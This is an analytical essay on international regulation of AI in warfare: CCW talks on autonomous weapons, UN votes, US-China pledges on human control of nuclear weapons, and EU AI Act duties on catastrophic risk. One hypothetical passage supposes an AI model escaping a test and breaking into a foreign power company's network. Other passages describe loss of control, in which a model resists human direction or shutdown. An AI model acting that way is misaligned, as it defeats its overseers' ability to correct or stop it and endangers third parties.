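International humanitarian law, the law of war, requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. A commander cannot meet these requirements with a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, therefore wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. It also wants to ban those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes conditions such as limits on the type of target and on where and how long the weapon operates, and a human who can switch it off.

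Under the ICRC's proposal, a warship could keep a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, because the gun attacks objects, works in a small area for a short time, and has a crew beside it. The proposal would ban a drone that searches a town for men with rifles and kills those it finds. Many governments would only regulate such a drone. According to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, the CCW talks had not addressed a ban on targeting people by August 2026.

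### What China, the United States and Russia would forbid

China supports a ban, but on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW, it gave an unacceptable autonomous weapon five features:

- it is lethal
- it has no human control during its whole task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions or targets
- it learns by itself and gains abilities that people did not expect

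If a weapon must have all five features to meet the definition, hardly any army would want one, since it could turn on its own side and nobody could stop it. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons. A drone that hunts people by itself but has an off switch would not meet the definition. In 2018 China made clear that it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, so it could go on developing them.

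The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, restricts them but does not ban any type. The department issued it in 2012, revised it in January 2023, and can change it again without congressional approval. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and a person need not approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

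The difference between "judgment" and "control" also matters for companies. After Anthropic refused to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons, OpenAI agreed to supply the department. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, quotes the reported wording of OpenAI's contract, which bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The directive calls for human judgment instead, so this clause may rule out very little.

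Russia sees no need for any new prohibition. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that there were no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia agrees that humans should control autonomous weapons, but wants each state to decide how.

### Four years of votes

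The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes first, and the full Assembly votes a few weeks later. The results below show votes for, votes against and abstentions. For 2026, they include only the committee's vote.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against in the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
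| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The totals vary partly because delegations miss votes. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the rise between the two votes in 2024 to five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, that voted yes only in the full Assembly.

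The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 under President Biden and against those of 2025 and 2026 under President Trump. The resolutions also became more demanding over that period, so the change of president may not be the only reason. The first mainly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The 2025 text called on the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), and the 2026 text called on it to start negotiating (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Biden's government had not wanted a binding treaty either and had promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI instead, but it could vote for a request for views without changing that policy.

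India also changed its vote, from opposing the 2023 resolution to abstaining in 2024. Israel abstained in both years and then began voting no. China abstained in 2023 and has not opposed any of the four resolutions in the committee.

### How the draft text gained support and lost content

In 2023 the CCW's members told a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, turned their proposals into a draft that he kept revising. The group met for 30 days over three years, and its mandate ended in 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year.

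When the experts met on 2 March 2026, just over 40 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. According to Varella, the number passed 70 by the end of the week, largely because a group of African states joined. After the last session, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of the treaty's parties.

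In March the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and, Varella reports, proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations thought this far too weak. The final report refers to both "control and human judgment", so the United States gave way on the term.

Governments adopted that report by consensus on 4 September. It describes what makes a weapon autonomous, which they had failed to agree on for a decade. It also confirms that the law of war applies to these weapons, that humans must keep control and judgment to comply with that law, and that humans cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

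The report also leaves out a lot of the draft. At the preparatory meeting a few days later, delegates listed what had gone:

- the need for weapons to be reliable and predictable, and for their use to be traceable
- human approval before a weapon materially changes its mission or targets
- new legal reviews after someone modifies a weapon
- a ban on unpredictable weapons
- ethical considerations

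Austria blamed a few delegations, which it did not name, that had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Løvold blames the United States and Russia. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, before the text was published, campaigners were already criticising leading countries for stalling.

Governments disagree about whether the report kept the two-part approach. France said the report confirmed it, while Cuba regretted that it was missing. The report restates existing prohibitions in the law of war, which may be what France meant, but it adds no new ban specific to autonomous weapons.

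### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In October, countries debated what the experts should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, leading to a draft protocol that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A protocol is a binding addition to the CCW. On 23 October, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028.

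The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and lost its first day to a dispute about who could speak. Russia blocked the agenda because it wanted to limit statements by observers, as reported in Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Once the delegates reached the subject, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal, and some wanted to finish within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank during the last two days:

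| When | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
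| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiation. This account comes from Løvold, who writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The last meetings were closed, so it relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but Jurist, a legal news service, confirms the result. The experts have two more years to draft an instrument, and governments will decide only at the end whether it is binding.

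The American role is less clear than the Russian one. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on the opening day that both countries looked set to resist negotiations. Jurist adds that the United States preferred voluntary rules. Løvold writes that both countries weakened the text during the week, but attributes the final objections to Russia alone. The United States might therefore have accepted the two o'clock version, which had already left open whether the instrument would be binding.

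The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than it seems. In 2019, on a Russian-sponsored proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. But that committee was instructed to produce a convention, whereas the experts on autonomous weapons have not been instructed to produce one or to include a ban.

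Governments and campaigners disagreed about how bad the deal was. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended it as a significant step forward. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that tired negotiators called it better than nothing. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called the deal "pushing the can down the road for two more years."

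### Where the other governments stood

The September transcript records what governments wanted before the bargaining began.

| Government | Next step it wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Ireland, Norway, Switzerland | Negotiations, with a binding instrument as the aim |
| Brazil, Cuba, Mexico, South Africa | Negotiations |
| France | Possibly negotiations, but open to another mandate |
| Germany, Italy, United Kingdom | A new mandate, with no demand for negotiations |
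| China | Further development of rules, under a mandate acceptable to all |
| India | More deliberation and exchange of national practice |
| Israel | Further discussion |
| United States | Work on how existing law applies, probably over several years |
| Russia | Further discussion, with no new restrictions |

In a statement only a few sentences long, China's delegate supported "continuous development of rules" but did not mention a treaty or a ban. Nobody has reported what China did on the final night in November. Since Russia was certain to object, China never had to say whether it would have accepted negotiations.

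India warned against stigmatising new technologies and obstructing legitimate research. It also told the meeting that countries "inhabit different security realities" and opposed starting a second set of talks elsewhere.

Iran is not a party to the CCW, so it could neither approve nor block the result. It abstained in the General Assembly in 2023 and 2024. Ukraine is a party but did not speak in the September debate. It had abstained on the 2024 resolution, as had Poland and the three Baltic states, which are near Russia and have been rearming since it invaded Ukraine. Europe is therefore also divided, since Austria and Ireland are among the most determined supporters of a treaty.

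Ukraine has good reason to be cautious about prohibiting autonomous weapons, because Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and software that can finish the attack without the pilot solves that problem. Stop Killer Robots says autonomous weapons are already in use in Ukraine. According to ABC News, activists know of a few cases in conflict zones in which armed drones struck targets independently, but their use has not become widespread. The two accounts may differ only over how much autonomy a weapon needs to count as autonomous.

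A government's political system is a poor predictor of its position on autonomous weapons. Communist Cuba wants much the same next step as democratic Austria, while the United States and Israel have voted with North Korea and Belarus. Military interests are a better predictor, since most opponents either build these weapons or expect to need them, but there are exceptions. France is one of the world's largest arms exporters and would accept negotiations. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and a much stronger neighbour, has asked for a ban since 2013.

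### How one state can stop all the others

The CCW takes decisions by consensus, which in practice means that none of the 128 parties objects. It does not vote, even on the agenda, whereas many other UN bodies can settle a deadlock by voting.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that two annual CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting their agendas, a few days before the Review Conference. The EU attends as an observer and often uses its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia had demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day, in a "non-politicised manner", and that the session stop if any country complained. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected.

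The consensus rule has defenders among governments that want some regulation. Singapore argued in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant autonomous weapons stayed out of it. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them out of the CCW, because its members include countries with very different security interests. Consensus keeps Russia, China and the United States in the talks, but the CCW has not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

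Negotiations can start without consensus under Article 8 of the convention. According to Stop Killer Robots, any state can propose a protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. Seventy parties have already said they are ready to negotiate on the draft text, but they meant negotiations that everyone had accepted, and some may not want to start without the major powers. Article 8 also requires a conference to adopt new protocols the way governments adopted the convention itself, by consensus, so a majority could probably start negotiations but not finish them.

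### The route that led to the landmine ban

Governments have bypassed the CCW before. In 1996, its first review conference tightened the existing rules on anti-personnel landmines but failed to agree on a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a total ban. Governments negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it that December.

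The General Assembly is another option. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3.

The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the landmine ban, but its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines has almost ended. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hope for a similar effect. The day before the conference opened, Løvold reported that the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, had urged Norway to prepare a parallel process modelled on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

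A ban on autonomous weapons may achieve less than the landmine ban did. By the 1990s many generals thought landmines had limited military value, whereas armies are now competing to make their drones more autonomous. The landmine ban has also weakened. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left it since late 2025 because they fear a Russian attack, and Ukraine has said it no longer considers itself bound during the war. Several of these countries abstained in a 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, so they would be unlikely to sign a new ban soon.

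A treaty without the major powers would still bind its members, and might make it harder for their companies to supply parts to non-members. But governments as different as Austria's and Russia's would not agree in practice, because only Austria's would have accepted the rule.

### Is a new treaty necessary?

Russia and the United States both rely on existing humanitarian law, which forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. A state that ignores that law would probably ignore a new treaty too. In March some delegations also opposed the concept of human control because it does not appear in existing law. Pakistan replied that safeguards should be judged by whether they can meet the challenges of this century, not by whether their wording is old.

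The existing rules leave gaps. If a commander releases a drone over a town for twelve hours and it attacks six vehicles, the law requires someone to judge whether the expected civilian harm in each attack would be excessive, but it doesn't specify whether one judgment made before launch is enough for all six. The American delegate conceded in September that the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply. The CCW has also added a specific ban to the general rules before. In 1995 it prohibited blinding lasers, although the law of war already forbade unnecessary suffering.

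Another argument against a ban is that autonomous weapons could spare civilians, in which case banning them could lead to more deaths. Russia told the September meeting that these weapons have great advantages and can reduce harm. A machine does not shoot out of fear or revenge, and it may identify a tank more accurately than an exhausted soldier.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the premise in early 2026, saying that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The systems have improved since then and will probably keep improving, so unreliability may not remain a good reason for a permanent ban. The two-part approach answers the argument about precision better, because a weapon that reliably hits tanks would be regulated but legal. The objection is stronger against the ICRC's ban on targeting people, which would apply however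 accurate the weapon became. Supporters of that ban rely on an ethical argument that doesn't depend on accuracy. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reports that Egypt said, when the committee passed its first resolution, that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people.

The hardest problem for a treaty on autonomous weapons is verifying compliance. A drone that needs a person's permission to fire can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn the first into the second overnight. Inspectors could not count autonomous weapons the way they count missile silos, so a government that obeyed the treaty would have to trust that its rival had not changed the code.

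Supporters can point out that states accept many rules of war that no inspector checks in advance, including the ban on blinding lasers. The landmine treaty relies mainly on members' own reports. After an attack, investigators could examine a drone's records to find out whether a person chose the target, if the drone kept such records and its owner handed them over. A traceability rule would have helped ensure that drones kept these records, but governments removed traceability from the draft in September.

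## Nuclear weapons and the US-China statements on human control

The United States and China have agreed in writing on one specific limit on AI in their own armed forces. In November 2024 both governments affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge is short and not legally binding, and it doesn't cover most of what AI could do in a nuclear crisis. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, but the only new military pledge from those meetings was oral, and only the American side has described it.

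### What the nuclear powers have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the first joint promise in a paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They described this as long-standing policy, so the promise required no change from any of them.

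American officials then urged China and Russia to match the promise. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss military uses of AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they nevertheless agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

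Russia has joined neither statement. Its best-known system for nuclear retaliation, Perimeter, dates from the Soviet period and is often called the Dead Hand. According to published accounts, it was designed for a war in which an attack had killed the leadership. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and the system lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a bunker could order a launch. Because people still made the final decision, Russia could probably accept the Biden-Xi sentence without dismantling Perimeter. Its refusal since invading Ukraine to discuss arms control separately from the war may better explain why it has not joined.

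In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. More than a hundred states supported it, but the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against. The American vote shows that a government can accept human control over nuclear weapons in its own statements and still oppose a UN text with much the same aim.

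American domestic rules on human control of nuclear weapons are also weaker than they were in 2024. The Biden administration's list of forbidden AI uses for security agencies covered nuclear decisions, but it almost certainly lapsed in June 2026. A defence law from December 2024, which the president cannot repeal alone, still states that it is national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

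### Warning, targeting and advice

A decision to use nuclear weapons comes near the end of a longer process:

1. Satellites and radars detect what may be an attack.
2. Officers judge whether the warning is real.
3. Advisers present the leader with options, including targets.
4. The leader decides.
5. Crews check that the order is genuine and launch the weapons.

The Biden-Xi sentence covers the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons and would be hard to reconcile with a machine that launched missiles without an order. It leaves both countries free to use AI to detect attacks, assess warnings, select targets and recommend a response.

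Those earlier steps can determine what the leader decides. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be a false alarm. He was right; the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. If software had assessed the warning instead and passed it to the Soviet leader as confirmed, a human would still have decided whether to use nuclear weapons, as the 2024 statement requires, but with false information and only minutes to think.

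The 2022 promise by the three Western powers is broader, because assessing a warning is part of "informing" a decision. But "involvement" could mean as little as an officer glancing at a computer's conclusion and forwarding it. People also tend to defer to automated systems that have usually been right (automation bias), and better AI may make this worse.

Banning AI from early warning outright could remove a safeguard. A system that compared data from many sensors might have recognised the reflected sunlight in 1983, and faster analysis could give a leader more time. A rule requiring people to check the evidence independently of the AI might be more useful, but neither the 2022 nor the 2024 statement includes one.

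### Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model could find unknown flaws in software. MacCarthy and Schonander call that announcement the turning point in the effort to restart talks on AI risks. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*. When a reporter asked which ones, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time."

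The two governments signed nothing on AI in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue. Bessent doubted that there would be talks if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to write American best practices and values into the protocol and then spread them to the world, but China would be unlikely to describe the purpose that way.

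After Xi visited Washington in late September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it.

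China confirmed both arrangements. Its foreign ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing and managing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). That memorandum may do more to prevent a nuclear war than the AI channel, because the two militaries could use it in a crisis with any cause.

The governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the ministry, when asked about the American term, said it "attaches importance" to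 Trump's adoption of it.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some guardrails, but gave no details. The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He called the agreement very important, and AsiaOne lists it among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

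China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has only one sentence about AI. In it, Xi calls on both countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control.

| Point | Bessent's account | China's account |
|---|---|---|
| Whose view is it? | Trump and Xi "agreed" | Xi's own |
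| What is the human role? | Humans should "always be involved" | AI "always remains under human control" |
| What does it apply to? | Military decisions | AI in general |
| Does it mention nuclear weapons? | No | No |
| What form does it take? | Remarks in an interview | Written report on a government website |

Bessent described the pledge in three ways that differ in scope. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". All three versions would cover a nuclear strike. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would violate the first version but probably not the other two.

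"Involved" is also weaker than "under human control". A general who approves an air campaign in the morning is involved in it, even if software picks every target for the rest of the day. In his 10 November speech, Bessent had talked of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American diplomats had also preferred "judgment" to "control" in the talks on autonomous weapons.

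Xi had used almost the same words about human control twice before he spoke in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports them from Shanghai in July, and its *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports them from the White House in September. The Chinese account is therefore poor evidence that the leaders reached a new agreement in November.

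The American and Chinese accounts are compatible. Trump and Xi may have discussed military decisions, and Chinese officials may have chosen to publish only the general principle. But no written statement released after the talks includes Bessent's version, and as Treasury secretary he has no authority over the armed forces. The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended within a day of his interview, without a mandate to write such a rule. On the day of the summit, Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

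### Whether the dialogue has met

There is no public evidence that the new dialogue held a separate meeting by the end of November, when one was due. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a channel for AI concerns in New York on 20 September, before Xi's visit. Both governments later described the November session as the next one, so they may have counted New York as the first.

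*U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) paraphrases Bessent as saying on 10 November that the two countries were still "currently establishing" the dialogue. He expected the Shenzhen summit to advance it. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had announced no separate date. The leaders' conversation two days later may have been the only exchange, though officials could also have met without announcing it.

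Public statements also do not specify who would staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident or what a government should do after receiving a warning. Suppose an American model escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network. An early call from Washington could persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident. If Washington did not think the incident serious enough to report, Beijing might mistake it for an attack.

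### A cheap promise that nobody can check

Leaders give up almost nothing by promising to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, because they already want to make the decision to launch themselves rather than leave it to a computer. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that in 2024 the US and Chinese governments negotiated only when and where to announce the policy. Neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's.

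China also has less need for a machine that can launch missiles quickly. Its official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later. The Pentagon believes that China is now preparing to launch on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. If so, Chinese leaders will have less time to decide and will be more tempted to automate the launch.

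In 2019 the American defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might need its own "dead hand", an automated system that would respond with decisions made in advance, because they feared that faster missiles would leave a president too little time to react. Their concern about time is reasonable, but a system that retaliates automatically can also retaliate against a false alarm. The real test of the pledge will come if a government decides that waiting for a human has become too risky.

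As with autonomous weapons, outsiders cannot check whether a government keeps its promise of human control. No nuclear power would let a rival examine the software in its command system, because the rival could learn how to disable it. Even an inspector with full access could not easily tell whether an officer weighed a warning or just accepted the computer's assessment.

Verification matters less here than for limits on missiles, though. Secretly keeping extra missiles gives a country a military advantage, while secretly letting a computer decide whether to launch makes it faster to act but risks starting a war by mistake. The country might even want its enemies to know about the system, since a secret one cannot deter anyone. Leaders who see things this way have little reason to cheat.

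### Symbol or first step?

Analysts disagree more about what should follow the nuclear pledge than about the pledge itself. MacCarthy and Schonander see it as a possible model for further understandings, in which each country announces a policy it has adopted for its own reasons. They call this "parallel" action, a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They want the new dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts, without bargaining, and would leave red lines until the two sides trust each other more.

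Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants the talks to produce agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the two governments could set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines, including one on "autonomous military escalation". MacCarthy and Schonander consider both ideas too ambitious for now.

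China may have stronger reasons to cooperate than it did in 2024. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first suspected Mythos was hype, then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this worry gives China an incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication.

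Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is also hopeful. He said in the Associated Press report republished by ABC News that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and military dialogue suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Two specialists whose views EconoTimes summarises are more cautious. Christopher LaRoche argues that the countries still have no shared criteria for reporting an incident or common understanding of how to respond to one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks they could start by sharing non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust may hinder this.

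The evidence so far favours the sceptics. In the two years after Lima, the United States and China did not publish a joint statement extending the nuclear pledge to warning or targeting, and Russia did not join the pledge. Nor has the pledge visibly changed how either the United States or China runs its nuclear forces. It still has some value, because an officer or adviser who opposes automation can cite their own leader's promise.

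Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If Bessent described their agreement correctly, they could publish it there in a single sentence.

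## Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

The EU, China and the United States have no general law against building or releasing an AI model that could help cause a catastrophe, but they ban some of the weapons that such a model could help someone make. The EU and a few American states require developers to plan for catastrophic risks, but mostly let them decide which models are too dangerous to release.

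### The weapons are already illegal

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members from developing, producing or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a similar rule for toxic chemicals and also forbids using them as weapons. China, Russia, the United States and every EU country have joined both treaties. Both bans apply regardless of the tools used, so a government that used AI to design and make a nerve agent would still break the chemical convention.

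Both treaties bind governments, which must outlaw the same conduct by people under their control. In the United States, for example, someone who makes a biological weapon can go to prison for life. In 2004 the UN Security Council extended the duty to countries outside the treaties through Resolution 1540, which is legally binding, unlike the General Assembly's resolutions on AI. It requires every UN member to prohibit terrorists and other non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to prohibit others from helping or financing them.

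Verification is much better for chemical weapons than for biological ones. International inspectors visit chemical plants, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Nobody inspects for biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons convention but secretly ran the largest such weapons programme in history. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, though he gave few details. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 collects reports from governments but has no inspectors.

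No comparable treaty bans cyberattacks by governments. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention requires its members to criminalise hacking. They must also criminalise selling a program designed mainly for hacking if the seller intends a crime, but this rule does not cover general-purpose AI models because they are not designed mainly for hacking. No treaty deals with loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human direction and people cannot correct or stop it.

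### Why a weapons ban does not cover the model

In 2021 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, tested how easily someone could misuse their drug-discovery software. The software normally avoided toxic molecules, but they set it to look for them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 of them, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of these chemicals and broke no treaty, and a company that released the same software to the public would probably not have broken one either.

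The Chemical Weapons Convention bars governments from helping anyone make a chemical weapon, and American law forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher knows that the student plans a violent crime. But a developer that sells a chatbot to millions of people does not know what any one of them is planning.

Resolution 1540 may offer a way around this problem. It requires governments to control exports of weapons-related technology, including anything they put on their own control lists. A government could list a dangerous AI model and would then have to control its export, but the resolution does not require any government to list one.

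This gap in the law matters most for biological weapons, because arresting the culprit does not stop an epidemic. It is harder to say how much an AI model adds to the danger. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but failed to make an effective biological weapon before it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon. Much of the difficulty is in laboratory skills that textbooks barely cover. The fear is that a model could advise a group like Aum on those skills.

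### Europe makes developers judge the risk

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not name any ability that a model must not have (the text is available in *Article 55*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties also apply to open-source models.

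The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that developers must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
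- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

For each of these risks, a developer must define measurable levels of danger based on what a model can do, including at least one level that its model has not reached. It must explain which levels it considers acceptable and why, and leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary withhold or recall it.

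This commitment resembles a capability ban, but each company sets its own limit. One developer might set it at a model that can guide a biology student through making a known virus, while a competitor sets it at a model that can help an expert design a new one. A model that could only guide the student would be too dangerous for the first company to release but acceptable to the second. The code restrains developers somewhat by requiring them to use state-of-the-art tests, justify their limits and show the AI Office an unredacted copy of their plan, and the office can disagree.

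Companies also rarely withhold a model that reaches a limit. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had passed the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. It released the model with stricter safeguards. Companies can change their limits too. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections.

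Most of the relevant companies have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, though Meta refused in 2025. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter could also influence what people elsewhere expect of advanced AI developers.

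### What the AI Office has enforced since August

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking an Article 5 ban is 7% of turnover, so the EU can fine a company more for selling a social scoring system than for failing to control a model that could help terrorists.

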